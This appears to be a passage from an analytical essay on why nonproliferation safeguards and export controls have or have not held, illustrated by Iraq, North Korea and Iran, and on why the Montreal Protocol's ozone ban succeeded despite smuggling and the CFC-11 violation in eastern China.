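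These tools work best at sites that a state has declared. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help find undeclared ones. A state that adopts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into other locations, usually on 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but some with substantial nuclear industries, including Brazil, refused for years.

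Export controls are meant to keep the plants from being built. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their export rules, keeps one list of nuclear equipment that members may sell only under safeguards. A second list covers dual-use goods, such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools. Since 1992 members have also required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just the one receiving the goods. The rules are not binding under international law, and each government enforces them through its own licensing system.

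### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Since then China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have built weapons and kept them, while South Africa gave up the ones it built. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996.

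Nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than 20, but Kennedy's figures are a poor estimate of what would have happened without controls (the NR in Young's formula), because he was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. A better comparison is with the countries that showed interest. Maas counts 31 to 38 weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, of which ten produced a bomb. Many of the others stopped before the NPT or the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, so the controls cannot account for all of them.

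### India, Iraq, Libya and North Korea

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and announced the test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use them peacefully. India had not joined the NPT, and no inspectors monitored the reactor. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to most countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The penalties did not last. The United States imposed further sanctions when India tested again in 1998, lifted most of them within about three years, and in 2008 persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from their main condition for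 exports, which was also inspection of all nuclear facilities.

Iraq was an NPT member, and IAEA inspectors had visited its declared facilities regularly through the 1980s without reporting a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a research centre that the regular inspectors had been visiting. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so exporters were not watching for it. Iraq also had a centrifuge project, which relied on German engineers and parts. UN inspectors dismantled the programme, but the trade-off between inspection and security caused serious problems afterwards. The discovery led directly to environmental sampling, the Additional Protocol and the dual-use export list.

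The export rules faced a harder test from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the early 1970s. He took home designs and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. Later his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received drawings for a bomb. The network ordered components from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai.

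American and British intelligence penetrated Khan's network by recruiting insiders. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya was giving up its weapons programmes, and American aircraft took much of the equipment away. It is hard to say how much the seizure mattered, because talks had begun before it and Libya badly wanted an end to sanctions. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him at once. Libya had sought a bomb on and off for three decades, but it never got a plant working, even after buying a nearly complete package.

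North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA inspect until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but chemical analysis of samples pointed to several occasions and showed the declaration was false. Separated plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so its composition shows roughly when it was separated. Inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

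North Korea's nuclear programme was detected before the country had a usable arsenal. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions came only after that test and became severe, especially from 2016, but North Korea has kept its weapons and built more. A military strike was very dangerous because North Korea's conventional artillery could hit Seoul, and China did not want the regime to collapse.

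### A country that gave up the bomb

South Africa secretly built six uranium bombs using its own enrichment process. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled around the turn of 1990, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. At the time of his order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where they had fought South African forces, and the Soviet Union was cutting its support for South Africa's enemies, so the weapons were losing much of their purpose. They were also an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some historians add that the white minority government did not want its successors to inherit them.

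Inspectors then had to establish that no material was missing, years after the plant had produced it. They used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it should have made, and compared this with the amount they found. The figures did not match exactly, but the IAEA eventually concluded that the discrepancy was within the uncertainties. South Africa could provide this evidence because it had kept its records and wanted to be believed.

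### Iran

Iran began its enrichment work with purchases from Khan's network in the 1980s and concealed it until an exile group publicly identified a plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow.

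In return for relief from sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, run about 5,000 old centrifuges at Natanz and apply the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce one bomb's worth of material from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and began enriching to 60% that April. Coe and Vaynman's model covers a state that loses its reward because it cheats, but Iran lost most of its reward while it was still complying.

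On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The visit never took place because Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

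The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) recounts that Israel and the United States argued Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The agency had access to every declared site until the attack. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the strikes and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

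In September 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Later that month European governments prompted the UN to reimpose the sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended, and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, as PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* describes. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November. The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

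By June the US and Iran had reached an initial agreement that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). They disagreed almost at once about what came next. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In October US Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

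International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors now have little access to Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but in the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr, the undamaged nuclear power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. It monitors the other sites through commercial satellite images. In February 2026, these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

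Iran's stock of enriched uranium is the most urgent problem. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg when the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is the source of the common estimate of ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for verifying such material every month, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency has not checked it since June 2025.

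Enriching the 60% material to 90% would take little further work. By the formula above, a plant whose waste was still 20% uranium-235 could turn about 49 kg of the 60% material into one significant quantity at 90% with about 60 units of work, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium. A group of 174 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do this in about four months, and more modern ones could do it much faster. These times exclude setting up the machines and turning the gas into metal. Even so, a plant far smaller than the ones that were bombed would be enough, which is why an enrichment plant at an unknown location worries the agency.

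Iran's uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that in November 2025 the IAEA still believed that the stocks had not left the sites where Iran had kept them, though Iran might have moved them within those sites. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) describes a later CNN report, based on American intelligence sources, that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches to the stock. The sources said that this would complicate any transfer and could help Iran claim that it could not reach the uranium. If Iran has buried its stock, digging it out would take time and satellites might notice, but none of this amounts to verification.

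On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, both hold vetoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies any breach and blames the attacks for the loss of access. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Before the vote, the four Western governments that proposed the resolution argued that safeguards are not negotiable and that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

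Talks continued in November, but the positions were far apart. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), and President Trump said Washington did not need a deal (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

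As far as anyone knows, Iran has not built a bomb, so the ban on acquiring one still holds there. But the inspections that could confirm this have collapsed, partly because of the bombing and partly because Iran has refused to let inspectors return since. The bombing was the harshest penalty ever applied to an NPT member over enrichment. It destroyed centrifuges that inspectors had been able to count, and they cannot find the nuclear material that survived.

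What happens to Iran's stock will matter much more to the treaty than the deadlock at the 2026 review conference. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and failing to adopt one does not change any country's legal obligations.

### Can a country build centrifuges on its own?

Khan's customers bought their first centrifuges, but R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that countries can develop them without a foreign seller. He reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that most of the successful programmes had no foreign assistance. In his view, other scholars concentrated on Pakistan, Iran and Libya, where foreign help sped up the work, and wrongly concluded that such help was necessary.

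Kemp concludes that technology controls will not hold back a determined state for long, because an early centrifuge can be simple to build. Soviet engineers developed a basic design in the 1950s. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had worked on it as a prisoner, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 with very little help. Modern export rules concentrate on special steels and carbon fibre, which make better machines, but a country can build a poorer machine with more ordinary materials and tools. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than the enormous gas-diffusion plants of the early Cold War, because they are compact and use little electricity. Kemp therefore argues that policy should concentrate on why states want weapons.

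One objection is that many of the countries in such a sample were advanced industrial states. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could make centrifuges without help, but their success is weaker evidence that Libya could. Kemp can answer that 1960s engineering is now within reach of many middle-income countries. But a country with the machine tools may still be unable to run a long and complex project.

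The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that nuclear weapons projects slowed down mainly because leaders interfered with their scientists and destroyed professional standards. All seven countries that launched dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years. Export controls tightened in the 1970s and may also have slowed the later projects, and his figures cannot separate the two causes.

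Foreign help may even have slowed some programmes. Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that countries which buy designs and parts may fail to develop the know-how they need to use them. This makes Libya's failure weaker evidence that centrifuges are difficult in general. It also suggests that a country working patiently on its own might do better than Khan's customers did.

The other defence of export controls is that they help to expose programmes. A country that has to buy abroad through front companies leaves contacts, shipments and disgruntled middlemen for intelligence agencies to find, as happened with the *BBC China*. A fully domestic programme would leave fewer such traces. If Kemp is right, the states most likely to escape export controls would also be the hardest for inspectors to catch.

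Kemp's evidence gives good reason to doubt that export controls can permanently stop a competent state. They can still be useful, because delay gives other pressures time to work. More than a dozen countries have run enrichment or reprocessing plants, and his argument implies that considerably more could. If that many countries could make a bomb, something other than export controls must explain why so few have.

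### Why do so few countries have nuclear weapons?

Japan is the clearest example that access to fissile material does not determine whether a country builds nuclear weapons. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, and has its own enrichment technology, but it has not built a bomb. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium and have not built weapons.

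*Nuclear Politics* (2017), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, draws on the histories of sixteen countries to argue that security explains why states forgo nuclear weapons. In this account, a state wants a bomb only if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. It can get one only if its own forces or an ally's protection deter an enemy from attacking before the bomb is ready. Protected states like Japan therefore do not need a bomb, while weak and unprotected states are attacked before they can finish one. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the attacks on Iran fit the pattern. North Korea was poor, but it could devastate Seoul if attacked, and it succeeded in building a bomb.

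Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have worked better than they seem to. They have rarely stopped a programme already under way. But since the late 1970s, when Congress made American penalties close to automatic, states that depend on the United States for trade or protection have known that a weapons programme would bring sanctions, and they have not started one. The states that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions have mostly failed in the cases where they were imposed. Miller supports this with case studies and a statistical analysis of which states pursued weapons. The United States forced Taiwan, for example, to curb its nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who was passing information to the CIA defected.

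Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that whether governments seek nuclear weapons depends on how their leaders stay in power. Governments that rely on exports, foreign investment and economic growth avoid nuclear weapons because the resulting isolation would hurt their supporters. Leaders who rely on nationalism and a closed economy have less to lose and may gain politically from a bomb. She uses this to explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan held back from nuclear weapons while several Middle Eastern governments pursued them.

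These three explanations are hard to separate because the same countries often fit all of them. South Korea, for example, started a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It was allied with the United States, had an export-based economy and had a lot to lose from sanctions, and it stopped under American pressure.

Cases where the explanations disagree are more useful. Egypt faced a nuclear-armed Israel without a dependable nuclear protector, yet never seriously pursued a bomb. This is hard to explain with a theory based on threats, although Debs and Monteiro can reply that Egypt was too exposed to an Israeli attack. Solingen's explanation fits Egypt better from the 1970s, when Anwar Sadat opened the economy to foreign investment, than in the 1960s under Gamal Abdel Nasser. Pakistan depended on American aid and was under American sanctions in 1979,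 but it kept pursuing a bomb because it feared India. Miller's deterrent works only while the United States is willing to use it, and the United States relaxed the pressure after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful.

South Africa is the best evidence that demand matters, because no supply control forced it to give up the weapons it already had. It did so as the threat receded and isolation became too damaging. Libya is the best case for supply controls, since it wanted a bomb and had money but was failing to build one even before it gave up.

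Few states have built nuclear weapons, probably more because few have wanted them than because enrichment plants are scarce. Alliances and the fear of sanctions account for part of that low demand. Scarcity still matters because it makes building a bomb slow and hard to hide. Iran took about two decades to go from its first centrifuge purchases to its first enriched uranium, and in that time other governments discovered the programme, negotiated over it and imposed sanctions. If a state could make a bomb in a month from goods on open sale, other governments would have no time to respond in these ways, even if the state depended heavily on their trade or protection.

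## Why did the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals hold?

Enriched uranium has always been a rare material under government control. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were ordinary industrial chemicals, and by the 1970s people all over the world used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They are cheap, non-toxic and so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light splits the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a two-step cycle:

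Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. Bromine from halons, a family of fire-fighting chemicals, also destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs deplete ozone in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

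### The 1987 deal

The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of the CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1999. A couple of dozen chemical firms made nearly all the world's supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter, so most governments had few or no plants to regulate.

The Montreal Protocol requires each country to limit both its production and its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If it had limited only production, a country could have closed its own plants and bought the chemicals from a country outside the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the consumption limit reduced this problem, which economists call leakage, and so made countries more willing to join.

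Members of the Montreal Protocol can quickly tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Speeding up a chemical's timetable takes a two-thirds vote, and the result binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Members used this rule to turn the 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 into a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) finds it astonishing that scholars have paid so little attention to the voting rule.

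Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year got a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use. This did not persuade most of them to join. Before the members met in London in 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users in the developing world that had joined. According to one forecast, China and India alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

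In London the members therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and a proposal put to a vote needs a majority of each group. China joined the treaty almost immediately, and India followed in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion.

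A weakness of combining a grace period with guaranteed payment was that a country could build new plants and later collect money for closing them. In 1996 China applied for funding to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee had already refused to pay for any plant built after August 1995. It then also required countries to show that their total use of a chemical was falling before it would pay to convert or close a factory.

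In 2000, DeSombre still considered it an open question whether the large developing countries would phase out CFCs or hold out for more money. Nearly all of them met their 2010 deadline.

### How a trade ban can tip countries into a treaty

Treaty members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. The negotiators also considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts concluded that customs officers could not identify such products.

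Barrett regards the trade ban as the main incentive to join and comply with the Montreal Protocol. In his general theory of treaties, a country does best by staying outside while others bear the cost. Under a trade ban, a country that stays outside loses trade, and it loses more with each new member because it has fewer countries left to trade with.

These numbers are illustrative and are not Barrett's. Suppose there are 150 countries, every treaty member acts, and c = 10 and b = 3, as in the earlier example. Each country outside the treaty also loses 0.1 in trade for every member. A country that joins loses 10 and gains 3 from its own action, a net loss of 7. If n countries are already members, staying out means losing 0.1n in trade. Joining is better when 0.1n is greater than 7, so more than 70 countries must already be members.

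| Countries already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | 53 |
| 50 | 145 | 143 |
| 70 | 203 | 203 |
| 100 | 290 | 293 |
| 149 | 432.1 | 440 |

Without the trade ban, joining would leave a country worse off by 7 however many others had joined. With the trade ban, a country wants to join only if most others have. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is much easier to solve than free riding. Once everyone has joined, no country wants to leave, so the only difficulty is getting enough countries to join that the rest want to follow.

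Payments reduce the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile. If the Multilateral Fund covered 4 of a country's 10 units of cost, its net cost of joining would be only 3, and joining would be worthwhile once more than 30 countries were in. The treaty also protected early members from acting alone, since it came into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

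The example leaves out the trade that members lose by refusing to deal with outsiders. If each member also lost 0.1 for every country still outside, the tipping point would rise from 70 to about 110. The threat would then be least believable at the beginning, when members have the most trade to lose by carrying it out. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to block imports, because CFC producers inside the treaty would otherwise have lost business to producers outside it. He thinks many proposed climate tariffs lack this incentive. He adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

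According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban on trade with non-members, because the threat was enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* similarly reports that the refrigerant market open to outsiders kept shrinking until countries had little choice but to join.

It is hard to prove that an unused threat worked. The usual example of the trade ban's influence is South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, which joined the treaty in 1992. China and India are evidence that the ban was not the only reason countries joined. Both could make their own CFCs, and DeSombre points out that producers outside the treaty could have formed a rival trading bloc. China and India joined after the Multilateral Fund was created. The trade ban probably worked best on countries that depended on imported CFCs or exported products containing them,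 while countries that could supply themselves wanted money.

### Would countries have stopped anyway?

The United States hardly needed either incentive. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, that Barrett had compiled from American government figures.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net benefit |
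|---|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how economists value deaths in the distant future. But even if the benefit of acting alone were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be about six times the cost. Because b was larger than c for the United States, the country never faced the dilemma in Barrett's model. Sunstein argues that this explains why the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, pushed for a strong treaty.

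The same figures help explain why rich countries paid into the Multilateral Fund. Full participation was worth about $2.2 trillion more to the United States than acting alone, roughly a thousand times what all the rich countries together had paid into the Fund up to 2007.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), doubted that the Montreal Protocol had much effect at first. Many countries had cut their CFC emissions substantially by 1989, before the treaty required it. Richer countries had cut more, as economists would expect if each country were simply choosing how much protection it wanted.

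DeSombre accepts that most rich countries met their targets early, but she denies that this means the targets were easy. She argues that industry would not have changed its processes so completely without international rules, because firms were responding to limits they expected. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence also ends before the full phase-out. Voluntary action could plausibly explain the first cuts by rich countries, but it is a poor explanation for China's decision to stop making CFCs, which came only after China was promised money.

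### Substitutes came after the threat of regulation

DeSombre shows that the ban held even though replacements were not already available for most uses. DuPont had found other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for other CFC substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, during treaty negotiations. That year the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, announced that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future.

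By 1988 companies including DuPont were announcing competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses, and more followed in the early 1990s. DeSombre attributes this speed to regulation, which had guaranteed demand for substitutes. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so no firm would have developed them if customers could have kept buying CFCs. A worldwide limit created a market worth billions of dollars for whoever made the best replacement.

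Taxes then closed much of the price gap. In 1990 the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by how much damage each one does relative to CFC-11, a common CFC. By 1995 the base rate was $5.35. In the mid-1990s many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have cost without the tax.

The companies that stood to lose CFC sales were also the best placed to make the replacements, so they had less reason to fight the treaty. American producers also had reason to support it, because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them.

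The value of defecting, as defined here, was substantial in 1987, because users were already spending heavily on CFCs and most had no equally good and cheap alternative. Within about a decade, that value had collapsed for new equipment, partly because of the restriction. The availability of substitutes is therefore hard to treat as an independent cause of the treaty's success. But regulation cannot create a substitute that is chemically impossible, and nobody in 1987 could be certain that affordable substitutes existed.

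### Can other treaties copy it?

DeSombre subtitled her article on the Montreal Protocol "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". The treaty covered a limited set of man-made chemicals with a limited number of industrial uses. The rich countries most worried about the ozone layer had also caused most of the damage, so they could achieve a great deal by regulating their own firms. Scientists resolved the main uncertainties faster than they are likely to in other cases. Climate change involves many more gases, released by far more activities, and the countries that care most about it are not always the largest emitters.

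She also worries about the precedent set by paying poorer countries. Every major global environmental agreement negotiated since then has promised to cover their extra costs, and some governments may delay steps they would otherwise have taken because they expect others to pay.

Barrett agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but he gives more credit to the treaty's design because ozone protection looks easy only in hindsight. In 2008 he suggested that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal could control three families of industrial greenhouse gases better than the Kyoto Protocol did. One of those families was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do not harm ozone. Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The treaty's approach therefore carried over to another problem, but that problem involved many of the same firms,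 kinds of equipment and officials. This supports DeSombre's caution about applying the approach to fossil fuels or to technologies outside the chemical industry.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The phase-out in rich countries created a black market almost at once. Smugglers could buy CFCs where they were still legal, including Mexico and other developing countries in their grace period, or from Russia, which had failed to stop production on time. DeSombre describes two common tricks. One was to declare that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then never send it on. The other was to label new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal and hard to tell from new ones.

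Most of the demand came from car owners. About 90% of American cars had air conditioning, and converting a unit to a new refrigerant cost $200 to $800. Legal CFCs cost at least ten times as much as smuggled ones, and a garage could make up to $2,000 on one canister.

In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value smuggled. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market, although nobody knew the true figure and companies selling legal products had reason to be alarmed. Jerry Mahlman, an American government scientist, warned that even 10% cheating could stop CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

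DeSombre predicted that the black market in CFCs would shrink without threatening the treaty, and it did. Large industrial users avoided smuggled CFCs, which were often impure and could get a company into trouble with the tax authorities. Demand also fell as old cars wore out, because new ones used other refrigerants. American lobbyists won halons an exemption from most of the tax, and little halon was smuggled. This suggests that the price gap drove smuggling more than the ban itself did.

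Governments responded with penalties and payments. American courts sent some smugglers to prison, and from 2000 an amendment required members to license imports and exports. Members gave Russia more time instead of cutting off trade with it, and foreign donors helped pay for closing its CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

### The CFC-11 mystery

The treaty has no equivalent of nuclear inspectors. Governments report their own production and trade each year. But released gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can estimate how much the world is emitting without entering a single factory:

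emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

In the 2000s the atmosphere held a little over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, mostly from earlier decades. Sunlight destroyed about 2% of it, or roughly 100,000 tonnes, a year, but the total fell by only about 45,000 tonnes a year, so emissions were roughly 55,000 tonnes a year. Old foam and refrigerators, which leak the gas for decades, could account for those emissions.

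In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Their paper, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain only part of the slowdown. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had started to rise and fall with other industrial gases arriving from East Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

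In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location of the emissions using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When wind from a polluting region reaches a station, the concentration of CFC-11 jumps above its normal level. The researchers used weather models to trace that air back along its route, then looked for the map of emissions that best explained the jumps over several years.

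Rigby's team found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because few stations elsewhere could detect it.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam companies directly. In *Blowing It* (2018) it reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. CFC-11 is not difficult to make, and production was concentrated in a few large firms in 1987 because of how the industry had developed.

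The Chinese government denied that the problem was on this scale, but it inspected foam makers across the country and closed illegal production sites. In 2020 a court jailed the head of a foam-materials company for ten months, though emissions had already fallen by then. Studies published in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level before the rise, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level or below it.

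China's illegal CFC-11 emissions were small compared with global emissions in the late 1980s, which were around 350,000 tonnes a year. The breach was also short-lived, which is good evidence that the treaty can correct violations, particularly since no member had to threaten China with a trade ban. But it took about five years for anyone outside China to report the problem. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, because the harm builds up over decades, though a nuclear inspection system that slow would fail. The discovery also depended on luck, since the illegal factories were upwind of two good monitoring stations.

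### HFCs and the gas nobody can account for

HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the members agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which requires rich countries to cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that starts later must cut by 85% by 2047. Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Secretariat estimates that the cuts will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

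Almost all members have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified begins in 2033, so most members joined well before they could lose any trade. They may have joined in anticipation of the ban, for the funding, or because the new refrigerants were ready.

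HFC-23, an extremely potent greenhouse gas, is an exception. Factories produce it as unwanted waste when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Since 2020, countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Earlier, under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, some factories earned almost twice as much from destroying HFC-23 as from selling HCFC-22. Barrett notes that this gave them a reason to make more of both.

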